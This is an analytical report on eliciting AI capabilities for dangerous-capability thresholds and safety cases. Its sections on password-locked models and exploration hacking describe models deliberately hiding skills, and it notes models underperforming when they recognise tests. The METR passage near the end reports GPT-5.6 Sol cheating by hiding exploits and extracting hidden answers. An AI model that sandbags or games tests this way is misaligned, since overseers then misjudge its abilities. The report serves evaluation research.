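Testers judging danger should also consider who could have written the prompt. A user who must already know the answer to write the prompt gains nothing from the model. But if an expert posts a prompt full of advice online, people who could never have written it can use it, so testers should count it among the resources of any user who could find it. They should also count a dictionary that the model finds through a web search, since the user doesn't even need to know that it exists.

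Tools raise a similar problem. A language model connected to a chess program will play superb chess, but the model contributes almost nothing, because anyone who follows the program's advice will play just as well. Testers can detect this by measuring uplift against people who have the tool but not the model.

It is hard to decide how much fine-tuning still counts as elicitation. Someone could "fine-tune" a network with random weights on trillions of tokens and get a frontier model, but the random network didn't have the model's abilities before that training.

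### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Someone with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, but teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more data and computing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden skill and a model without the skill can both score zero at the start.

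Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation using a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a limited budget. The limit matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. They sort behaviours into those the model produces regularly, those that are rare but turn up in enough attempts, and those behind a barrier, which require a series of unlikely steps. Training that makes an accessible behaviour more common is elicitation, and training that makes a new behaviour accessible is creation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

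On this definition, whether training creates a skill or elicits it depends on how many attempts someone can make. If a model writes a good timetable once in 1,000 attempts, someone who can make only ten will probably never see one and will think that training created the skill, while someone who can make 10,000 will have seen about ten before training. If success needs 12 choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly one time in ten, the chance is one in a trillion, so for practical purposes the model lacks the skill until training supplies it.

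Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much information fine-tuning writes into the model. Before training on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer was to the model, in bits. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 50% costs one bit, and in general the cost is −log₂ p. After training, they measure the average cost of new answers of the same kind. The excess description length is

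EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trained on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average cost of a new answer afterwards. It adds up how much worse the model was along the way than at the end.

Suppose three models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each starts by giving both answers a probability of 50%. After training, two of them give the correct answer a probability of 97%, which is a loss of about 0.04 bits per question.

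| What happens in training | Bits absorbed |
|---|---|
| The cost drops from 1 bit to 0.04 after five examples | About 5 |
| The cost falls steadily over all 1,000 examples | About 480 |
| The answers are random, so the cost of new ones stays at 1 bit | About 0 |

The models in the top two rows start and finish with the same scores, but training had to put about a hundred times as much into the second as into the first. The first model probably already had the skill and only had to learn that the questions required it.

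Experiments with real models show a similar pattern. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to the same standard, and that a few bits from a single example sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

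*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures elicitation by the number of parameters trained. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold reading comprehension, so the skill must have been in the model already. But 10,000 parameters hold 20 kilobytes, enough for a French–English word list of perhaps a thousand entries, so at that size some of the gain could be new knowledge.

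Changing a model's style seems to require training very few parameters. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) trained a model on a made-up word, "~kidmode", that makes its answers simple enough for a child. This required training 4,096 parameters, compared with 3.4 million for an ordinary light form of fine-tuning. When prompted for an "anti-~kidmode" answer, the model gave a more technical one, although "anti" was already in its vocabulary. The training apparently attached a label to a range of styles the model could already produce.

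Many researchers think that most supervised fine-tuning is like this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence that about 1,000 examples are enough to turn a pre-trained model into a well-behaved assistant, and that forcing in new facts at this stage makes the model invent more things. This is somewhat reassuring about knowledge a model never had, but not about knowledge it absorbed in pre-training and doesn't normally show.

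None of these measures gives a sharp boundary between eliciting a skill and teaching it. Skills are usually part latent and part missing, and the number of bits depends on the training method as well as the model. Nobody can count the bits until someone has done the training. For setting a threshold, the cost of the training may be more useful than whether it elicited or taught the skill. If $1,000 of fine-tuning gives a model a dangerous skill, people with $1,000 can have that skill either way. The distinction is more useful for predicting surprises, because a latent skill could appear soon after release, when somebody publishes the right few examples.

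### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

To find out whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues "password-locked" capable models, training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

Fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

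Poor examples worked much less well. A locked model trained on a weaker model's examples outperformed the weaker model but usually stayed well short of its own best. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this as a weakness in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise for any task that a model could do better than everyone available to write examples.

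Without good examples, they rewarded correct answers instead. This recovered most of the skill in programming but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in 2025. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), they found that fine-tuning was generally the most effective way to unlock such models, ahead of prompts with worked examples. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which training on one correct example of the test task fully restored every hidden skill, while prompting was unreliable. Some models that had not been hiding skills also improved, presumably because ordinary prompts had not brought out their full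 ability either.

Training on other tasks, where the models had not been underperforming, didn't unlock anything. The training apparently has to include questions on which the model is underperforming. This is consistent with the finding that examples from one subject unlock others, because all of the subjects in that experiment were locked. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that examples from an unlocked subject helped little.

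Reinforcement learning can fail altogether. Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid the approaches that would score well on AI research and biosecurity tasks, then tried to recover the skills with a common form of reinforcement learning. In this form, the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt gets credit of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

so training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails in the same way, they all equal the average and there is nothing to favour. The models kept their skills hidden through the training, but fine-tuning on a set of harmless example solutions quickly brought them back. A model with no hidden skill at all would produce the same flat results under reinforcement learning, so testers can't take a failed run as proof that the ability is missing.

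These experiments probably make fine-tuning look better than it is. The researchers mostly added the locks by light training, which may be easy to reverse. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into a tiny model from the start, unlocking it took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a harder lock that also changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing, and tests whether acting directly on the parts of the network involved can undo it. Most of the experiments also used tasks with clear right answers. A single example is much less certain to bring out a skill such as running a long research project, where even experts disagree about what good performance looks like.

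### Why a refusal is not a failure

Refusals make a score hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 100 chemistry questions from a school exam, refuses 40 because they mention acids, and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the score is 54%. But a model can refuse questions whether or not it could have answered them correctly, so its ability on this exam could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. It scored 90% on the questions it answered, but using that as the estimate would be a guess, since the refused questions may be harder.

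To narrow the range, developers can give the exam to a low-refusal test version. They can make one by omitting part of the safety training or reversing it with more fine-tuning, and the Frontier Model Forum says they may also train it on the abilities that worry them. If this version scored 88%, most of the original refusals would have been on questions the model could answer. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training can damage other skills or add new ones. The low-refusal version also shows what people could do if they had the weights and could retrain them, while the version on sale is closer to what an ordinary customer gets.

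A model that never refuses can still underperform. Redwood Research suggests that a model trained only to be helpful might keep some aversion to harmful tasks, or give the answer a typical person would give when it could give a better one. Redwood thinks developers can probably remove the aversion by including some dangerous tasks in the helpfulness training. Underperformance confined to a few important tests would be harder to remove this way, because it might never show up in that training. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, training models not to refuse did not bring out their hidden skills, but a single correct answer to a test question did.

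## How far elicitation moves the threshold

Elicitation raises a model's score without training a new one, so a fully elicited smaller model can be as dangerous as a larger one tested in the ordinary way. How much smaller it can be depends on how many points elicitation adds compared with extra training compute.

### A formula for the shift

Suppose an ordinary test gives a model trained with compute C a score of

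T(C) = a + k × log₁₀ C

where a is a constant and k is the number of points the score rises for each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose also that full elicitation adds g points at every scale:

F(C) = a + k × log₁₀ C + g

If d is the dangerous level, the ordinary score reaches it when log₁₀ C = (d − a) / k, and the fully elicited score reaches it when log₁₀ C = (d − a − g) / k. The difference is g/k, so the dangerous scale falls by a factor of

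10^(g/k)

In an invented example, the score rises 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, elicitation adds 15 points, and an ordinary test first shows the dangerous capability at 10^28 FLOP. Elicitation then raises the score as much as 10^1.5, or about 32, times more compute would, so the fully elicited threshold is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who set a limit of 10^27 FLOP would expect a tenfold margin, but a model trained with a third of that limit could already be dangerous.

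Because g and k are in the exponent, modest errors in either make a large difference:

| Points added by elicitation (g) | Shift if k = 5 | Shift if k = 10 | Shift if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10-fold | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 15 | 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 25 | 100,000-fold | 320-fold | 18-fold |

The shift is largest where extra training compute helps least. It adds to the yearly improvement in training methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a 32-fold shift equals about three years of that improvement.

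### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. But most tests have a minimum and a maximum score, and the curve flattens near both. As it flattens, k approaches zero and the formula gives enormous factors. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, which chose its answers by majority vote. On one mathematics test, the line implied a gain equivalent to using 1,200,000 times as much training compute. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong shape.

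If a task is impossible without a tool, k is zero. For example, more training won't let a model run a program if nothing connects it to a computer. When k is zero, the formula gives an infinite shift, which only means that training compute is the wrong unit for measuring the gain from the tool.

Elicitation may also add more points to large models than to small ones. Suppose it adds 15 points at 10^28 FLOP, but 5 points fewer for every tenfold reduction in compute. In an ordinary test, a model at 10^27 FLOP would score 10 points below the dangerous level, and elicitation would add those 10 points. Full elicitation would then lower the threshold tenfold, to 10^27 FLOP, instead of 32-fold. Testers should therefore measure g on models near the lower threshold, not only on their largest model.

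The score also has to represent the dangerous ability. A 15-point gain on a school mathematics exam is weak evidence of how much elicitation would help someone plan an attack. And k has to come from models that differ only in compute, but real models usually also differ in data and training methods.

### Why a few points matter in a long task

A long chain of steps, like the 32 in the UK AI Security Institute's practice network, demands high reliability. If the steps are independent and elicitation raises the success rate of each from 90% to 97%, the overall chance of success rises from

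0.9³² ≈ 3%

to

0.97³² ≈ 38%

The model would go from almost never finishing the task to finishing it more than a third of the time, but a tester who looked only at single steps would see a 7-point gain and might ignore it.

Gaining those 7 points through training could also take a lot of compute. If every tenfold increase in training compute halved the failure rate per step, cutting failures from 10% to 3% would take about 55 times as much compute. That factor doesn't depend on the number of steps, because training and elicitation both work by making each step more reliable. But the number of steps does determine whether going from 90% to 97% reliability per step makes a harmless model dangerous.

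Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a network at the start may fail at everything that follows. An agent can also sometimes recover from a mistake. If it always noticed a failed step and could retry it once with the same 90% chance of success, its success rate per step would be 99%, and it would finish the task 72% of the time. So a scaffold that reports errors to the model could improve results on a long task more than switching to a model that is somewhat better at each step.

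### Early estimates in training compute

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, Davidson and colleagues used the same formula for one of their estimates. An agent scaffold called LATS had scored 71 on a question-answering test, compared with 32 for a simpler scaffold, so g was 39. On the same test, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with an estimated ten times the training compute, so k was 15. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore

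10^(39/15) ≈ 400

They called this very uncertain, because a line through two models proves little.

Most of their other estimates are lower bounds, based on cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. For example, one small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This beat a model trained with 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Worked examples in the prompt also gave a gain of more than 26-fold on one language test. Step-by-step reasoning gave more than 9-fold on many tests, and methods for choosing among thousands of candidate programs gave about 6-fold.

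Most of the enhancements studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. An enhancement equivalent to five times the compute would lower a threshold of 10^28 FLOP to 2 × 10^27, and one equivalent to 20 times the compute would lower it to 5 × 10^26. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some enhancements added nothing to the cost of running the model, but others could make it 100 times more expensive to run.

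The estimates probably lean high. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results from other researchers, who had reasons to choose tests that made their methods look good. Davidson and colleagues also got a much lower estimate of the gain from step-by-step reasoning when they used a different family of models. They suspected that combining several enhancements would give less than the product of the separate gains.

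These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning, tool use and instruction-following into their models. An ordinary test therefore already includes much of what counted as an enhancement in 2023, and today's elicitation gap is what further enhancements can add. The earlier tests covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so they show how cheap improvements can be but not how far those improvements would move a threshold for weapons.

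### One model on two harnesses

A much more recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, compares how the model performed in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a session when it gets long (compaction).

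| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two harnesses reached their best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, at different effort settings. At the maximum effort setting, switching harnesses changed the score by about 36 points. The gap might have been wider on a harder test, because the Provider Adapter's score was already close to 100%.

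At maximum effort, the better elicited run also cost less, at about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter compared with $26,000 with the standard harness, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same game. Testers therefore can't assume that the more expensive of two runs is the better elicited one.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same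 conclusion.

News reports then compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so about 55 points of the apparent 92-point improvement came from the newer model and 37 from the change of harness and settings.

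Nobody outside OpenAI can convert these points into training compute, because OpenAI hasn't published how much either model used. The result also comes from puzzle games, which ARC Prize describes as deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, so it isn't direct evidence about weapons. But a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning would lower its score on any long task, including those testers use to look for dangerous abilities.

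ARC Prize also watched Astra in a third harness, where Astra could run its own code. Astra wrote a set of tools for each game. For one maze game, it built a route-finder and then a program that predicted where the guards would move. People need less skill to elicit a model well when the model can build part of its own scaffold.

### Bigger token budgets in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of elicitation on tasks much closer to a weapon. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that it and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large token limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so that models could keep track of long sessions. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would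 have concluded that the models could not do them.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further point cost more than the last. Even so, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive because testers have to repeat many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

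AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase (2.8 doublings) takes about 13 months, so someone who tested only with 2.5 million tokens might notice a capability about a year after it became available.

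A tight token limit reduces performance most on the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises nearly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a limit that is ample for an hour's work can be far too low for a week's. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete AISI's 32-step practice network, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from the same institute, checked whether this holds outside cyber by running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five other benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of them the software told it whether each submitted answer was right. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the usual budget.

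| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
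| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were both small (0.3 points), but for different reasons. Testers already give models a large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, and the study didn't quite double it. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold, but the score barely changed. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a great deal between models.

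On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, by contrast, all ten models it tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The software running the models signalled when they had succeeded, which helps a model keep trying until it does. Feedback also increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any answer in it was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The original scores therefore overstate how much a large budget would help someone who can't tell good answers from bad.

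Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, which contradicts the formula's assumption that g is constant. If testers keep the same token limit from year to year, their results will understate what the models can do by more each year.

AISI's cyber results are the best evidence that elicitation moves a threshold developers use, but they come from practice targets without defenders. Like the models in these tests, a real attacker would usually find out whether an attempt had worked, but thousands of failed attempts on a live system might alert its defenders.

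### Trading inference for training

AISI's results are in tokens, and the formula needs training compute. One rough exchange rate, which the philosopher Toby Ord has used, is that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. If someone multiplies inference by m, the equivalent increase in training is then

m^(2/3)

AISI's twentyfold increase in the token budget would have the same effect as using about 7 times as much training compute, lowering a threshold of 10^28 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A thousandfold increase in the token budget would lower it to 10^26 FLOP.

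The main limit of this rate is that it applies only when more inference keeps improving scores. On HealthBench more inference hardly helped, so no amount of it would have replaced a better-trained model. The rate also depends on the model's generation, since older models gained little from long reasoning, and on the harness. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised Astra's score by 45 points in the standard harness, but by less than 1 point with the Provider Adapter, where the score was already near 100%.

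The rate also compares two very different kinds of spending. A company pays for inference every time somebody uses its model, so a thousandfold increase would be ruinous for a popular product, but someone who needs a dangerous result once would pay only once. A thousand times the average cost of AISI's attempts is about $10,000, which many people could afford even if they could never pay for a large training run. Whether the extra inference would help them depends on the task.

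### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much fine-tuning could add to the model's abilities in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team played the part of a skilled group with millions of dollars for computing. The team trained the model to stop refusing, then to perform as well as possible in both areas. It compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that had not reached the company's High threshold in either area.

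Fine-tuning substantially raised the model's scores on several biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The released version refused every question in one set and scored zero, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. But the fine-tuned version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an existing open model, with web access. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

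Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model, including o3, scored zero on the practice networks without hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose among several actions, added no more than 4 points. Many of the remaining failures came from general problems unrelated to hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

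OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. This is some of the most direct evidence about weapons-relevant ability, because the test started from a capable model, allowed a substantial budget and measured the areas the thresholds cover. It suggests that refusals accounted for much of the gap in biology, and that fine-tuning may add little to a model that already has good general training.

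The study by Wallace and colleagues may still understate what is possible. They acknowledge that their training datasets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that restoring material OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training might have helped. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so those may have been more dangerous than the comparison suggests. The team worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

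The cyber result and AISI's large gains came from different methods used on different generations of models, so they don't necessarily conflict. AISI found that models from before November 2025 made less use of large token budgets than newer ones. A small gap in one generation is therefore weak evidence of a small gap in the next, and fine-tuning results can't rule out large gains from inference.

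### Do current models have large unused abilities?

Some people think that every leading model can do much more than anyone has yet got it to do, and they call this unused ability an overhang. They argue mainly that companies move on to the next model before they have properly studied the last one. People kept discovering new things GPT-3 could do for years after its release, and researchers three years from now will probably know better ways to use today's models. If so, a model that just reaches a threshold in a test may have passed it some time ago.

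Sceptics reply that developers already capture most of the easy gains, because these gains are profitable and because reinforcement learning brings out abilities on a huge scale. They note that one model scored 67% on a popular programming benchmark with a simple single-tool scaffold and 74% with a better setup. Outside testers have spent months improving scaffolds, but the developer's next round of training then improved the model more. Sceptics also ask for an example of something useful that today's models could do but nobody has got them to do. Their opponents answer that the lack of examples means little, because few people have tried hard enough.

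Both sides have a point, partly because they are measuring different gaps. When GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 13.3% in the official harness, OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in its own products. Ordinary customers were already getting the model's full ability, so OpenAI saw none going unused. The testers still saw a gap of 25 points. Their gap matters for setting thresholds, and it can be large even if developers already use everything a model can do.

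The sceptics are probably right about tasks that computers can check, like programming, because developers train on these directly. The gpt-oss results fit this view. Even for these tasks, one sceptic conceded that vast amounts of inference might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress, close to the 13 months that AISI's figures imply. That gap is serious for a safety test, though modest for a product, because a company could release several models in that time.

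Tasks that are hard to check may be the exception. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on them, because nobody has a quick, reliable score for running a business or planning a year of research. Models that handle large programming jobs well have made silly mistakes when people asked them to run a small shop. They may lack the ability, or they may have it but not have been trained to apply it. One cautious approach is to assume that, with enough effort, developers could get a model to do these tasks about as well as the ones they train it on.

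Most weapons work in biology is hard for a model to check, because the real test is a laboratory experiment. AISI's gains were largest where a model could test its own work, and gpt-oss did no better on a multiple-choice biology test when its answer was the majority vote of many attempts. The gpt-oss result could reflect a real limit or a failure of elicitation, and the scores would look the same either way. An attacker without a laboratory would also have trouble telling good answers from bad ones, so much of the model's unused ability, if any, would stay out of reach. A group with its own laboratory could check the answers and train the model on what worked, and the elicitation gap might then be much larger than any tester has measured.

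## Concluding that a model is below the threshold

A developer that wants to release a model usually argues that because the model couldn't do the dangerous task when testers asked it to, it probably can't do it for anybody else. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument doesn't depend on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, considered it the simplest argument for safety and the one developers mostly relied on at the time.

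It needs four premises:

1. The test covers the dangerous ability.
2. The model did its best.
3. The testers elicited the model as well as real users could.
4. Nothing will improve the model much soon after release.

If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any premise is false, the model's failure on the tests is no longer good evidence that it is safe, though it may still be safe.

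### Does the test cover the ability?

Goemans and colleagues work through an example in which a person with some technical skill but no security training wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can't check that on a real power grid, so they use puzzles in which the solver must break into a program and find a hidden string. They also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles without the model.

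Developers can't test every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest. A model that can't help with a simple attack is usually unlikely to help with a harder one, unless an expert team lacks a single step that the model can supply. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, and a company in a hurry may prefer test tasks on which its model does badly. Outside reviewers can help with both problems.

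Goemans and colleagues propose that developers monitor a model after release for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, and take it offline if necessary. They acknowledge that the harm might come too fast for this to work, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Monitoring is a sensible defence against fraud or ordinary hacking, where the early cases do limited damage, but a poor one against an attack that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

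### Did the model do its best?

A model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. In its guidelines, METR (2024) calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the software might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might submit an answer without checking it even though it had plenty of tokens left. METR advises testers to fix such a failure and run the task again, or to count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult concept, there is no obvious fix, so testers should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but let any such failures in the final test stand.

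This leaves testers a lot of discretion. As a safeguard, METR said a reviewer can read the record of each failed run and check the explanation for it. METR also called its categories informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

The company hosting the model can also cause a misleadingly low score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that hosts may serve the same model with compressed weights or a shorter working memory. Testers can catch this by comparing a few results with the developer's published scores. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, whether or not they mention recognising it.

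### Did the testers match real users?

Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the concern is unskilled attackers. For skilled attackers, they want testers to use tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and to keep improving the setup until the obvious failures are gone and more work adds little. Testers can follow public leaderboards to see which methods others use.

A hostile government, however, won't publish its methods, and it may have data that no tester has, such as a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues would compensate by setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model could improve somewhat in real-world use without immediately becoming dangerous.

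Testers can also overstate a model's capability by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using two to five questions for exploration, typically 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remainder only for the final test. For a safety decision, this mistake is less serious than weak elicitation because it causes false alarms instead of missed dangers.

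### Will the result last?

In assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR drew on an earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or self-replication. METR judged the new model to be such an increment because nothing relevant to those risks had changed in its design, its training incentives or what it could act on. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend across earlier models.

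Progress has been regular enough that a small change to a well-studied model is unlikely to produce a huge jump in capability, which is a fair defense of the premise. But *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, points out that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. The premise is safer for a model far below the threshold than for one just below it, where a developer needs the premise most.

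### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task ten times and always fails. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so at 95% confidence, the model could still succeed about a quarter of the time. An attacker can also try more than once. The table shows the highest success rate that a run of failures still allows, and what somebody could do with that rate in 100 independent attempts.

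| Test runs, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of success is no more than 5%, a tester needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with about 100 attempts, that means 5,840 runs. At the average of $10 a run in AISI's cyber tests, these would cost about $58,000, which a large developer can easily afford. A trial in which people work in a laboratory for weeks could never have that many runs.

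Counting only complete successes also discards information. A model that always fails at the third of 32 steps is much further from success than one that always fails at the thirty-first. METR's guidelines suggest checking that success rates fall as tasks get harder. If a model does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation is probably at fault.

Running one task thousands of times gives little evidence about other tasks. A tester who has 40 tasks and reserves 30% for the final test will have only 12 tasks in that test. If the model fails all 12, it could still succeed on up to 22% of similar tasks.

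More runs don't repair weak elicitation either, because they only measure the same setup more precisely. Let b be the elicitation gap in the success rate. The typical error in the tester's estimate of the fully elicited rate is

√( b² + p(1 − p)/n )

where p is the success rate in the tester's setup and n the number of runs. If p is 5% and full elicitation would give 20%, then b is 15 percentage points. With 10 runs the typical error is about 16.5 points, and with 1,000 runs it is still 15. The tester would do better to spend some of that money on a good scaffold.

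### One model, three time horizons

Scoring can matter as much as elicitation. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software tasks it completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

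| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs. By comparison, giving models 20 times as many tokens in AISI's cyber tests made the horizon about seven times as long.

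None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that steals the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work, but it might have been able to do the work and taken the shortcut because it was easier. The right treatment also depends on which danger the threshold covers. Stealing the answer shouldn't count as doing the research if the threshold is about AI research, but breaking into the scoring system is evidence of the relevant ability if the threshold is about hacking.

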